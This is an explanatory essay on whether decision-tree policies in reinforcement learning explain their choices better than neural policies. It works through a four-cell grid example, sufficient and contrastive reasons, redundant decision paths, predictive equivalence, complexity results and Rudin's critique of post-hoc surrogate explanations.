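# Can decision trees explain their choices where black-box reinforcement-learning policies cannot?

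## Policies, decision trees and kinds of explanation

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which action to take in each situation. The rule it learns is called its policy. The policy is usually a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers that turns a description of the situation into an action. It can also be a decision tree, a chart of yes/no tests that a person can follow from the top down to an action at the bottom. Many researchers prefer trees for this reason, and they often say that a tree explains its choices, while a network needs a further method to explain it after the fact. "Explain" has several meanings here, and distinguishing them takes a little theory and an example small enough to check by hand.

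### A four-cell world

In *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes*, Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2026) built such an example to test whether reinforcement learning can produce trees directly. Their world is a square, two units on each side, with four cells. The agent's position is (x, y), where x increases from left to right and y from bottom to top, so the centre of the top-left cell is (0.5, 1.5) and that of the bottom-right cell is (1.5, 0.5). At each step the agent moves right, left, up or down. The bottom-right cell is the goal, where every action earns a reward of 1 and leaves the agent in that cell. Every action elsewhere earns 0. The agent may start in any of the four cells.

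The position is the *state*, s, and the move is the *action*, a. The *reward function* R(s, a) gives the number the agent receives for taking action a in state s. Here, R(s, a) is 1 in the goal cell and 0 everywhere else. A *policy* π assigns an action π(s) to every state. This problem is a *Markov decision process*, which means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, and possibly chance.

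An agent that counted only the next reward would have no ground for preferring one move to another outside the goal cell, since all of them pay 0. Reinforcement learning therefore maximises the *return*, the sum of all rewards from now on, with the distant ones shrunk:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. According to Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), it keeps the sum finite when the task never ends and favours rewards that come sooner. Kohler and colleagues set γ to 0.99, so an agent already in the goal cell collects 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The best attainable return is 0.99 × 100 = 99 from a cell next to the goal and 98.01 from the top-left cell, which is two moves from the goal.

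Those figures are the values of states, V(s). The *action value* Q(s, a) is a finer measure, the return to expect from taking action a in state s and following the policy after that. For the best possible policy,

Q\*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[V\*(s′)]

where s′ is the next state and E averages over whatever chance there is in the move (in the grid there is none). If a move into the outer wall leaves the agent where it is, the action values for the grid come out as follows.

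| Cell | Right | Down | Left | Up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-left (0.5, 1.5) | 98.01 | 98.01 | 97.03 | 97.03 |
| Top-right (1.5, 1.5) | 98.01 | 99 | 97.03 | 98.01 |
| Bottom-left (0.5, 0.5) | 99 | 98.01 | 98.01 | 97.03 |
| Bottom-right, the goal (1.5, 0.5) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

In each row, an optimal policy takes an action with the highest number, and two rows have ties. Moving right or down from the top-left cell is equally good because both routes reach the goal in two moves, and no action makes any difference in the goal cell.

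### Why nobody simply reads a neural policy

An agent in training does not have this table. In Q-learning, a standard method, it starts with guesses, say zero everywhere, and corrects one entry after each move:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The term in brackets is the new estimate of the last move's value (its reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next cell) minus the table's earlier estimate. The learning rate α sets how much of that difference to add to the table entry. With α = 0.1, the first action taken in the goal cell raises that action's entry from 0 to 0.1. If the agent later moves down from the top-right cell while 0.1 is still the goal's best entry, the entry for that move rises from 0 to 0.1 × 0.99 × 0.1, or about 0.01. Repeated updates spread value backwards from the goal. Kohler and colleagues ran the method on the grid 100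 times, for 10,000 steps each, and it consistently reached an optimal policy.

A table works for four cells but is impractical when the state is a camera image or a set of continuous joint angles. A neural network then replaces the table, taking the state as input and outputting estimates of Q. Training adjusts the network's weights so that each estimate moves towards the reward plus the discounted value of what follows. Policy-gradient methods, the other large family, have the network output the action itself and adjust the weights in the direction that raises the expected return. Either approach is called deep reinforcement learning when the network has many layers.

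Either way, the policy ends up as a collection of weights that no person chose. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of attempts to work out what happens inside networks, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". For the grid, a person picks the reward, the discount factor and the learning rule. Training then adjusts the weights through many small corrections, and nothing in the procedure requires any of them to correspond to something a person would recognise.

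*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes why examining single neurons fails to explain how a trained network works. Single neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that the same neuron responds to several different kinds of feature, so no one label fits it. Attention heads, a larger component of language models, show the same mixture, and whole layers seem too coarse a unit. A network can also learn a method that is unfamiliar to people, even for a familiar task. One small network learned to do modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) with Fourier transforms, where a person would carry, and researchers understood this only in retrospect.

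Most of this evidence comes from language and image models. Policies for control tasks are often far smaller, so they may not be as hard to understand. But even for the textbook exercise of balancing a pole on a cart, where the state is four numbers and the choice is left or right, Kohler and colleagues trained some networks with two hidden layers of 128 units, or about 17,400 adjustable numbers. Anyone can feed such a network a state and see which action comes out, but it is much harder to follow the arithmetic in between and recognise a reason in it.

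A policy like this is a *black box*. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) uses the term both for a function too complicated for any human to comprehend and for one that its owner keeps secret. The first sense applies here, since publishing all 17,400 numbers would not make the policy comprehensible.

### Trees and paths

A *decision-tree policy* also assigns an action to every state, but with very few parts. In Kohler and colleagues' definition, each internal node tests one feature of the state, typically whether it is at most some threshold. Each branch stands for one outcome of the test, and each leaf holds an action. Every state follows exactly one route from the root to a leaf, and the policy chooses the action at that leaf. The *decision path* is this route, made up of the tests, their outcomes and the final action. The depth of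 a tree is the length of its longest path.

For the grid, a single test is enough: if x ≤ 1, go right; otherwise, go down.

The agent starts in the top-left cell, at (0.5, 1.5). Since 0.5 ≤ 1 is true, it moves right to (1.5, 1.5), for a reward of 0. The next step begins again at the root of the tree. Since 1.5 ≤ 1 is false, the agent moves down to the goal cell at (1.5, 0.5), again for 0. From then on the test is always false, so the agent keeps choosing down, stays where it is and receives 1 at each step. Its return from the start is 98.01, the best possible from that cell. According to the table of action values, the tree also chooses a best action in the other three cells. The return averaged over the four starting cells is 99.0. If the test were removed and the agent always went right, the average would drop to 49.75, because an agent starting in either top cell would end up against the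 right-hand wall and never reach the goal.

The tree "If y ≤ 1, go right; otherwise, go down" is just as good as this one. From the top-left cell, it sends the agent down first and then right. In the top-right cell, both trees send the agent down, but one does so because x is greater than 1 and the other because y is greater than 1.

### Reading the policy, or explaining it afterwards

Writers on explainable reinforcement learning commonly sort methods by when the explanation arises. *TREX* (2026), a paper on agents with several objectives, gives the usual definitions. An agent has *intrinsic interpretability* if its designers restrict it from the start to a form people can understand, such as a decision tree or a short program. *Post-hoc explanation* uses a separate method to explain the behaviour of a finished agent, typically an opaque neural network.

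The main distinction is between *intrinsic* explanations, which come from the policy itself, and *post-hoc* ones, which are produced for an existing policy. A decision tree can provide either, so the contrast is not quite between trees and networks. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), which reviews more than 250 papers, lists 10 works in which the agent learns a decision tree as its policy and 17 in which a tree imitates another, opaque policy. Explanations can also be *local*, covering one choice, or *global*, covering the whole policy. When an agent's policy is a tree, the tree is a global explanation and the decision path a local one, and both are intrinsic. Usage varies, however. Kohler and colleagues treat "local" and "post-hoc" as roughly equivalent, whereas Saulières separates them and notes that the field has no agreed taxonomy.

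Rudin argues against post-hoc explanation, in which a second model explains a black box. The second model cannot always agree with the black box, she says, because then the black box would be unnecessary. If it agrees 90% of the time, its explanations are wrong the other 10%, and the user may have no way of knowing which ones are wrong. Even when the two models make the same predictions, they may rely on different features. Her example is a model that predicts whether someone will be arrested again from their age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data she had seen, so a second model could reproduce the predictions fairly accurately with a rule based on race, which the original model does not use.

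### Four questions about one move

The agent is in the top-left cell and moves right. Someone who asks why might want to know any of at least four things.

They might want the conditions that triggered the move. With the one-test tree, the answer is that x was at most 1 and the leaf for that outcome holds "right".

Or they might want to know which conditions the move needed. This looks like the same request when the path has only one test, but a slightly larger tree from Kohler and colleagues shows the difference. Its root tests whether x ≤ 1. If not, the action is down. If so, a second test checks whether y ≤ 1, and the action is right if it is and down if it isn't. In the top-left cell, the tree follows the path "x ≤ 1, y > 1, go down". But the action would also have been down if x had been greater than 1. Since y > 1 is enough to determine the action, the move did not need x ≤ 1, even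 though that condition was on the path.

A more suspicious questioner might ask whether the account describes the process that produced the move. Suppose the agent chooses its actions from a table of Q-values that it learned by trial and error. Its choices happen to match those of the one-test tree in all four cells, and somebody offers the tree as the explanation. But the agent never compared x with 1. In the top-left cell, the Q-values for right and down were tied, so the choice depended on the tie-breaking rule, which can be as arbitrary as the order in which a programmer listed the actions. Kohler and colleagues report that the ordering of actions can bias Q-learning towards some optimal policies and away from others.

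Finally, the person may be asking what the move is *for*. Going right from the top-left cell brings no reward itself, but it puts the agent directly above the goal, the only cell that gives a reward, which it can then reach by moving down. The answer has to mention the goal, the reward and the next move, and these are facts about the world and the training objective as much as about the policy. Rudin, who wrote mainly about single predictions in areas such as bail and medicine, uses "explanation" for an understanding of how a model works, not how the world works. Someone who asks what an action is for wants some of both. A well-known conjecture, the reward hypothesis, holds that goals and purposes amount to maximising expected cumulative reward. If so, one might answer with numbers, 98.01 for right and 97.03 for left, though most people would probably rather be told that the move leads towards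 the bottom-right cell. *Reinforcement Learning* cautions that whether the hypothesis is true depends on what one means by goals and purposes.

The popular claim that trees explain and black boxes do not treats these questions as one, and its supporters are often defending different parts of it. When Kohler and colleagues write that people prefer trees because humans "can read their predictions from the root to the leaves", they mean that readers can see the triggering conditions. An earlier paper by the same three authors, *Limits of Actor-Critic Algorithms for Decision Tree Policies Learning in IBMDPs* (2023), goes further and states that trees "transparently reveal which features of the input are critical for making a decision", which seems to be a claim about what the decision needed. Rudin's claim that interpretable models come with explanations faithful to what they compute is about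 the process. None of these statements is about purpose. Some supporters also add a condition on size. The 2023 paper acknowledges that a tree can be too large to interpret. Ringer and Tokic, who regard trees as closer to human reasoning than networks are, insist in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) that a policy must be compact enough to read and simulate; the trees they set out to shrink had up to 1,024 leaves. The popular claim could therefore hold for one of the four questions and fail for another, so evidence for it on one question does not establish it for the rest.

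## What a decision path says, and how it differs from a reason

The one-test tree for the grid sends the agent right if x ≤ 1 and down otherwise. Suppose a learning program had added a test above it, with y ≤ 1 as the root test and the same test on x under both branches. The larger tree gives the same action as the smaller one in every cell, but it has four leaves instead of two, and all four paths include a condition on y. In the top-left cell, the path is "y > 1, x ≤ 1, go right". A reader could easily conclude that the agent goes right partly because it is in the top row, which is wrong, because it would also go right from the bottom row.

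The path is accurate, since the tree does test y on the way to the leaf and y is greater than 1. The reader goes wrong by assuming that the action depended on these tests because they came before it.

### Sufficient and contrastive reasons

Formal explainability research uses logic to define exactly what an output depends on. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) applies this approach to classifiers, which assign each input to one of several classes. A decision-tree policy with a fixed list of actions is a classifier whose classes are the actions, so the paper's definitions and theorems hold for it too.

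Take a state v, in which feature i has the value vᵢ and the policy π chooses action a. A set X of features is sufficient for a if

for every state s: if sᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then π(s) = a.

A set of features X is sufficient for an action if keeping those features at their current values guarantees the same action, whatever values the other features take. X is a *sufficient reason* (or abductive explanation) if it is sufficient and removing any one of its features would make it insufficient. A sufficient reason answers the question "why this action?"

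A *contrastive reason* answers "why not some other action?" A set Y of features can alter the action if

there is a state s with sᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside Y, and π(s) ≠ a.

Y is a contrastive reason if it can alter the action and no smaller set inside it can.

Both definitions require only that the set contain no superfluous features. An action can have several sufficient reasons, some with more features than others, so finding one is a different task from finding the shortest.

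The tree from Kohler and colleagues shows how the two kinds of reason fit together. It tests x first, and tests y only if x ≤ 1. The agent goes right if both coordinates are at most 1, and down otherwise.

| Cell | Decision path | Sufficient reasons | Contrastive reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-left | x ≤ 1, y > 1, go down | {y} | {y} |
| Top-right | x > 1, go down | {x} and {y} | {x, y} |
| Bottom-left | x ≤ 1, y ≤ 1, go right | {x, y} | {x} and {y} |
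| Bottom-right | x > 1, go down | {x} | {x} |

In the top-right cell, either coordinate alone determines the action, so the action would change only if both coordinates did. The path includes only x because the tree happens to test x first. A path can therefore omit a good reason for an action, as well as include conditions that don't affect it.

Every sufficient reason in the table shares a feature with every contrastive reason for the same cell. If the two had no feature in common, one could get a different action by changing only the features in the contrastive reason, so the sufficient reason would not guarantee the action. Izza and colleagues use the general form of this result, in which the reasons of each kind are the minimal sets of features that overlap with every reason of the other kind.

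A path is always sufficient, meaning that its conditions guarantee the action, because any state that meets them reaches the same leaf. But a path may also include conditions that aren't needed. A path is *redundant* if one can drop at least one of its features and the remaining conditions still guarantee the action.

A reason can be worded using exact values or using the conditions on the path. One example in the paper is a tree that predicts whether a person will reoffend. For someone aged 25 with two prior offences, the exact values give "two priors and age 25". Izza and colleagues prefer to reuse the path's conditions, which give "two or three priors and age at most 25" and cover many more people. For a policy with continuous features, only the second wording is useful, since an agent will hardly ever be at exactly x = 0.5 again. It still isn't the most general statement available, because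 the method drops whole features without widening the conditions it keeps. In the reoffending tree, any number of priors from two upwards would have led to the same prediction.

### How much longer than the reason a path can be

Suppose a robot must brake if any of its m obstacle sensors is on and must otherwise keep driving. Whichever sensor the root tests, the "on" branch ends immediately in "brake", and the "off" branch leaves the same problem with m − 1 sensors. Repeating this step shows that any tree that handles every case correctly has a path that tests all m sensors and finds only the last one on. That path ends in "brake", and the last sensor being on is a sufficient reason for braking, so the other m − 1 conditions are redundant.

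Izza and colleagues prove this for the logical function "x₁ or x₂ or … or xₘ". The proof covers every order of testing, so it applies even to the smallest possible tree. With 50 sensors, the path is 50 times as long as the reason, and the ratio grows without limit as m increases. They also show that a tree is free of redundancy only if each of its paths is a sufficient reason. The one-test tree for the grid qualifies, but they argue that few functions have a tree without redundancy and that a learning program is very unlikely to return one.

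Their most telling example comes from a program designed to find optimal sparse trees, which have the best possible trade-off between accuracy and size. It had produced a tree with eight leaves for tic-tac-toe boards. The tree's longest path tests five squares and outputs 1 if there is an X in the bottom right and top right and no X in the centre, top left or bottom left. But two of these five conditions are enough, because the tree outputs 1 whenever the bottom-right and top-right squares both hold an X, whether or not the other three squares do.

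### Removing the redundancy

Izza and colleagues give several methods for reducing a path to a sufficient reason. The simplest works as follows.

1. Hold every feature on the path to the condition the path sets for it, and leave all other features free.
2. Choose one of the held features and free it.
3. Search the tree from the root. At a test on a free feature, follow every branch. At a test on a held feature, follow only the branches that agree with the path's conditions. If the search reaches a leaf with a different output, hold the feature again. Otherwise, leave it free.
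4. Do the same for each remaining feature on the path. The features still held at the end are a sufficient reason.

In the tic-tac-toe tree, only three leaves output 0, and the search must avoid all three. The first requires no X in the centre, top left or bottom right. The second requires an X in the bottom right but none in the centre or the other three corners. The third requires an X in the top left but none in the centre, bottom left or top right.

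The centre can be freed because each of these leaves still conflicts with another held feature. The top left can be freed too. Freeing the bottom right as well would let the search reach the leaf that requires no X in the centre, top left or bottom right, so the bottom right must stay held. The bottom left can be freed, but freeing the top right would let the search reach the remaining two leaves, so only the bottom right and top right stay held.

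A single pass over the features is enough. Freeing more features can only open more routes through the tree, so a feature the method had to keep early on will still be necessary later. The number of steps for one path is at most proportional to the number of nodes in the tree times the number of features. When an action has several sufficient reasons, the order in which the method tries the features determines which reason it finds, and that reason may not be the shortest.

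Contrastive reasons are just as easy to find. Each leaf with a different output gives one candidate, the set of features on which its path conflicts with the current state. The contrastive reasons are the candidates that contain no smaller candidate, so a tree has at most one per leaf for any given state.

Removing redundancy shortens the explanation of an action without changing the tree or its policy, unlike pruning, which cuts off branches and may change what the policy does.

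The definitions are awkward for policies because they let the free features take any values, including combinations that never occur together in the world, such as a robot arm with two joints in the same place. A condition may then be kept only because dropping it could change the action in an impossible state. Izza and colleagues describe a version of their method that accepts rules excluding such combinations and still runs in polynomial time, but someone must first write those rules as Horn clauses, a restricted form of logic.

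### How common redundant paths are

To measure redundancy, Izza and colleagues trained trees on 67 public datasets with two programs, Interpretable AI and the older Incremental Tree Induction. On average, 32.1% of the paths were redundant in trees from Interpretable AI and 46.9% in trees from Incremental Tree Induction. The share varied widely between datasets. For Interpretable AI, it was 86% on a dataset of car evaluations but 0% on one of handwritten digits. In published examples of trees from programs that search for optimal sparse trees, 55% to 75% of paths were redundant. The team also checked 24 trees printed in textbooks, surveys and similar works, some decades old, and found at least one redundant path in each.

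This redundancy matters more in deeper trees. The researchers limited Interpretable AI's trees to a depth of six, and on average between 17% and 45% of the features on the redundant paths were unnecessary, depending on the dataset. That is one to three features on the longest paths, which adds little for the reader to remember. But in a tree of depth 48 for thyroid data, one path made 40 tests where five or six features would have been enough, though some of the difference is probably due to repeated tests of the same feature.

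The paper concludes that decision trees "ought not be deemed interpretable" as long as interpretability means succinct explanations. This conclusion depends heavily on that definition. The path still shows which tests led to the action, and in a shallow tree few of them are unnecessary. The more serious problem seems to be that a reader can mistake an irrelevant test for a reason, which can happen with a single extra test, as in the grid. In the paper's example, an irrelevant symptom on the path distracts a doctor from the symptoms that decide the diagnosis.

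All these trees classify tabular data, and none is a policy that an agent learned from reward. The theorem still applies to policies, but the percentages may not. They also don't measure how often an agent would meet a redundant path. The paper reports that redundant paths cover 20.1% of the feature space for one program and 37.7% for the other. These figures count every combination of values equally, but an agent may spend nearly all its time in a small part of that space.

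### Different trees for the same function

Redundancy can make a path longer than it needs to be. Even without redundancy, a path depends on the order of the tests, which can differ between trees that always give the same output. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (McTavish, Boner and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two trees for the function "X1 and X2". One tests X1 first, outputs 0 if it is false and goes on to X2 if it is true. The other starts with X2. The two trees agree on all four possible inputs, which is called *predictive equivalence*. But when both features are false, the path is "X1 is false" in one tree and "X2 is false" in the other.

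Each path is a sufficient reason, and neither is better than the other. A sufficient reason is defined only in terms of inputs and outputs, so the function has both reasons whichever tree represents it. The path an input follows, however, depends on the tree. This is useful to someone who wants to know how the program arrived at its output, since the path records the tests the program ran, but a drawback for someone who wants to know what the output depended on.

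This paper, co-authored by Rudin, the critic of post-hoc explanation, warns that trees can mislead because each one also implies "a *particular* way of evaluating the classifier". A common measure of feature importance shows the problem. Gini impurity is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of cases with output 1, and a feature's importance is how much the tests on it reduce the impurity. If X1 and X2 are each independently true half the time, the impurity of "X1 and X2" at the root is 2 × ¼ × ¾ = 0.375. The first test reduces it to 0.25 and the second to 0, so the feature tested first scores 0.125 and the one tested second scores 0.25. Swapping the order of the tests swaps the scores, even though the two features play the same role in the function.

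Two trees can be equally good without being equivalent in this sense. For example, the one-test trees on x and on y are not equivalent, because they differ in the top-left cell. The one-test tree on x is equivalent to its enlarged version with y at the root.

### Reducing a tree to a formula

McTavish and colleagues get rid of the order by converting a tree with two possible outputs into a logical formula. They write each path to output 1 as a list of conditions joined by "and", join these lists by "or", and simplify the result. They then do the same for output 0. For the enlarged grid tree, the paths to "right" give

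(y ≤ 1 and x ≤ 1) or (y > 1 and x ≤ 1),

which simplifies to x ≤ 1. The redundant test on y has disappeared.

For larger trees, they simplify with the Quine–McCluskey method, which dates from the 1950s. It first finds all the irreducible combinations of conditions that guarantee the output, which are the sufficient reasons across all inputs. It then picks a smallest collection of them that covers every input with that output. The authors prove four properties of the result:

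- The formula gives the same output as the tree for every complete input.
- If some feature values are missing, it gives an output exactly when every way of filling the gaps would lead to that output.
- No condition in any of its terms is redundant.
- Two trees have the same formula if and only if they are predictively equivalent.

When values are missing, a path can require a feature that isn't needed to determine the output. If X1 is unknown and X2 is false, the output must be 0, but nobody can get past the root of the tree that starts with X1. In tests on four datasets, with each feature value deleted with a probability of one half, the formula settled the output for between 2.4 and 3.9 times as many cases as the path of an ordinary tree of depth three. Another experiment assigned each feature a cost and used Q-learning to choose which feature to look up next. On every dataset, this had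 a lower average cost than following the tree from the root, and all the outputs stayed the same.

They also counted how often equivalent trees occur. For each dataset, they listed every tree of depth three or less whose score (its error rate plus 0.01 per leaf) was within 0.02 of the best possible. They then removed trees with trivial splits, where the last test on a path leads to the same output either way, and merged all trees with the same formula. The table gives averages over five splits of the data.

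| Dataset | Near-optimal trees | Without trivial splits | After merging equivalent trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (re-arrest within two years) | 12,785 | 3,913 | 2,135 |
| Coupon (whether a person accepts a coupon) | 666 | 136 | 55 |
| Wine Quality | 6,936 | 2,341 | 1,409 |
| Wisconsin (breast tumours) | 24,052 | 11,990 | 4,657 |

For COMPAS, there are only one-sixth as many distinct functions as trees. Most of that reduction comes from trivial splits, which an alert reader would notice anyway. Merging the remaining equivalent trees still cuts the number by a factor of 1.7 to 2.6, depending on the dataset. The table also shows how many different functions perform about equally well. Reasons computed from one of the 2,135 remaining COMPAS functions are exact for that function, but another function with almost the same score may have different reasons.

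### Corrections to the formula method

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, who also co-wrote the paper on redundancy, object to this approach in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025), first because it can take too long to run. They construct trees with r pairs of features and one extra feature, 6r + 3 nodes in all. In a certain state, the output changes only if the extra feature changes or if both members of some pair do. A sufficient reason must therefore contain the extra feature and one member of each pair, so there are 2ʳ different reasons, and the Quine–McCluskey method has to list them all. With r = 6 (39 nodes), the software that McTavish and colleagues had used took about 46 minutes. With r = 7, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev stopped it after more than 41 hours.

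They also object that the equivalence test can go wrong. A function may have more than one smallest formula, and they give an example with four features and two smallest formulas of four terms each. If the software picks one formula for the first tree and the other for the second, it will report that two equivalent trees differ. McTavish and colleagues had guarded against this by requiring sorted inputs and a deterministic procedure, one that always makes the same choice from the same input. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev accept that the theorem holds under those conditions, but they complain that the paper did not explain why the conditions were necessary and that nobody has formally verified that the software is deterministic.

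They then show that none of these tasks requires the formula. Comparing two trees means checking, for each pair of paths (one from each tree) that end in different outputs, whether any input satisfies both. If one does, the trees disagree on that input. If no pair has such an input, the trees are equivalent. For the two one-test trees on the grid, the top-left cell satisfies both "x ≤ 1, go right" and "y > 1, go down", so the trees disagree there. The number of steps grows only polynomially with the sizes of the trees. On a tree with 1,203 nodes and 401 features, finding one sufficient reason took 1.71 seconds, and comparing the tree with another of the same size took 3.7 seconds.

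McTavish and colleagues have answered at least in part. According to Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, the group reported examining the software's code and testing its results to make sure it was deterministic, which falls short of a formal guarantee. The group also published a fast method for handling missing values, a problem that Marques-Silva and Ignatiev say earlier work had already solved.

The corrections matter for applying the method to large trees, but they have little effect on the counts. The slow cases are trees constructed to make the method slow. McTavish and colleagues had already said that the method would be efficient only for trees with few leaves, and a tree of depth three has at most eight. The test may fail to merge equivalent trees, but it never merges trees that differ, so if the count of 2,135 is wrong, it is too high.

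### The same questions about a neural network

Sufficient and contrastive reasons depend only on inputs and outputs, so neural policies have them too. If a network agreed with the one-test tree in every state, its sufficient reason for going right from the top-left cell would also be the value of x, however its weights produced the choice. If trees have an advantage here, it must be that their reasons are easier to find.

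In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Pérez and colleagues (2020) judge a model's interpretability by how hard it is to compute answers to questions about it. Such problems are usually divided into those with a polynomial-time method, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, and those that are NP-hard or comparably hard. Nobody has a polynomial-time method for the hard ones, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

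A standard argument shows that checking sufficient reasons is hard for networks. Suppose that all features are 0 or 1. A unit that computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) then outputs 1 exactly when x₁ and x₂ are both 1, which is logical "and", while 1 − x is logical "not". Any logical formula can be built from these two operations, so any formula can become a network of about the same size. The empty set is sufficient for output 1 exactly when this network outputs 1 whatever the features are, which means that the formula is always true. Checking whether a formula is always true is a classic hard problem, and a quick general method for checking sufficient reasons in networks would solve it.

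Similar arguments cover the other questions. If we could quickly tell whether any change of features would alter a network's output, we could tell whether a formula can ever be true. If we could quickly compare two networks, we could compare the first with one that always outputs 1.

| Question | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Does this set of features fix the output? | Polynomial time | Hard |
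| What is one sufficient reason, of any length? | Polynomial time | Hard |
| What is the smallest change that would alter the output? | Polynomial time | Hard |
| Do these two models always agree? | Polynomial time | Hard |
| For how many values of the other features does the output stay the same? | Polynomial time | Hard |
| What is the shortest sufficient reason? | NP-hard | At least as hard |
| What are all the sufficient reasons? | The list can be exponentially long | The list can be exponentially long |

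Trees do well on the first five questions because their leaves divide the inputs into separate boxes, so a program can go through the leaves one at a time and check or count what is in each box. Finding the shortest reason is harder. It requires the smallest set of features whose values rule out every leaf with a different output, and the number of candidate sets grows exponentially with the number of features. Izza and colleagues note that this problem is NP-hard even for trees. A tree with yes/no features can be converted into a network of similar size, so the problem cannot be easier for networks in general.

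These results concern the worst case. A particular network may be small or regular enough for a program to find its sufficient reasons in reasonable time, and the argument does not show that the networks reinforcement learning produces are among the hard ones. For trees, a program is guaranteed to find a sufficient reason in reasonable time. The program is still necessary, because reading the path is not enough to tell which of its conditions mattered.

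The guarantee also depends on the size of the tree. For example, if an agent must go left when an odd number of 20 switches are on and right when the number is even, every path must test all 20 switches, because flipping an untested one would change the correct action. The tree therefore needs 2²⁰ leaves, more than a million, while a network can represent the same policy with a single layer of 20 hidden units. A method that runs in time polynomial in the size of the tree helps little when the tree grows exponentially with the number of features. The provable advantage is therefore limited to policies that fit into a tree of manageable size, and we cannot tell from complexity theory whether a given task has a good policy that fits.

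## Trees that are the policy and trees that imitate one

Many decision trees in reinforcement learning started as copies of a neural network. In a process called distillation, researchers train the network, run it, record which action it takes in each state, and fit a tree to the records. Learning a tree from reward, with no network to copy, is less common.

What a distilled tree can explain depends on whether it replaces the network. If the tree controls the agent, its decision path is the computation that chose the action, even though the tree learned its tests by imitating the network. If the network still controls the agent, the tree is a surrogate, and its path describes a calculation that played no part in choosing the action. The network may have chosen the same action based on other features.

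The same method can produce trees for either purpose. Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022) note in *MAVIPER* that other researchers usually class VIPER, a popular distillation method, as post-hoc, but that they use it to make "*intrinsically* interpretable policies for deployment". So they measured how well their trees performed the task rather than how closely the trees resembled the networks. This fits *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), which counts an approach as intrinsic if the readable model replaces the opaque one.

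### Agreement without faithfulness

Most papers on distillation report fidelity, because it is easy to measure. Take a set of states S, and count how often the tree and the network choose the same action:

fidelity = (number of states in S where the two actions match) / (number of states in S)

The figure depends on whether S contains the states that the network visits or the states that the tree reaches when it controls the agent. A tree can score well on the first set and badly on the second.

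A tree that often disagrees with the network it imitates may still earn as much return if the task allows several good ways to act, so agreement and return have to be measured separately. Neither measures whether the tree's tests correspond to anything in the network, which faithfulness requires.

In the four-cell world, a surrogate can have perfect fidelity and return and still explain the network incorrectly. Suppose the network computes "right if x ≤ 1, otherwise down" and ignores y. The agent always starts in the bottom-left or top-right cell, and recording stops when it reaches the goal, so the records contain only two different entries, "right" at (0.5, 0.5) and "down" at (1.5, 1.5). Tests on x and y separate these entries equally well, so a tree-fitting program could use either. If it uses y, the surrogate is "if y ≤ 1, go right; otherwise, go down".

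This surrogate agrees with the network on every training state and would earn the best possible return from both starting cells. But its explanation for the agent's move right from the bottom-left cell is that y was at most 1, even though y is the one coordinate the network does not use.

More data would expose this error, since the two policies differ in the top-left cell. If the surrogate agreed with the network in every conceivable state, the two would have the same sufficient reasons, but sampling cannot establish such agreement when the states are continuous.

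### Rudin's argument against surrogates

Rudin argues against post-hoc explanation on three grounds: a copy cannot always match the black box, its errors are hard to spot, and readable models often perform as well. If all three hold, people who use a black box with an explanation attached accept errors for no benefit. She concludes that high-stakes decisions call for models that are interpretable from the start.

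Her first premise is that "explanations must be wrong." Either the copy matches the original and could replace it, or it doesn't match. This seems correct for surrogates of a whole policy, with a small exception. A tree may need inputs that the network does not, such as a ball's position as a number where the network takes the raw picture. Someone who can't reliably extract that position would have a reason to keep the network.

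However, the premise only covers explanations that are themselves models, because Rudin defines an explanation as a separate model meant to replicate most of the black box's behaviour. A sufficient reason for a single action of a network is not such a model. It is exactly true of the network, and it is simpler because it covers only that action. Such reasons can be very hard to compute for networks.

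When the black box is a policy, some of the surrogate's errors are easy to catch. Anyone who has both models can run them on the current state and withhold the explanation if their actions differ, which is a failure in Rudin's first sense. This check does not catch the surrogate that tests y, which gives the right action but the wrong reason. Rudin considers this the more important failure.

Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate the risk that someone will be arrested again. By her account, the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that the fitted model depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But COMPAS seems not to be linear, and Rudin thinks it entirely possible that it depends on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. She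 would rather call such fitted models "summaries of predictions" or "trends" than explanations.

Defenders of post-hoc methods concede much of this. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) appeals to a dispute in philosophy of science over whether understanding requires completely true explanations. Those who think it doesn't can point out that scientists often learn from idealised models, and the paper holds that "carefully bounded approximations" can yield real understanding. But the paper means understanding of the phenomena a model is about, which it separates from interpretability, which aims at factual explanations of the model's own behaviour. A person asking why a policy moved right wants a factual explanation of the policy's behaviour, so the paper's defence does not apply to that question.

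*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of understanding of the model itself. It argues that post-hoc methods can, under certain conditions, give "objectual" understanding, roughly a grasp of the model as a whole, but can't give the explanatory understanding that a stronger reading attributes to them. This seems about right for surrogate trees. Someone who studies a high-fidelity surrogate will learn what the network tends to do, and may predict it well, without learning why the network did it.

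*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) describes critics who go further than Rudin and hold that any match between a post-hoc explanation and the black box's reasoning is "merely a matter of chance". That claim is too strong for a surrogate tree's actions, because training pushes the tree to choose the same actions as the network. It is closer to the truth about features, because training rewards the tree for using the network's features only when other features would give worse predictions.

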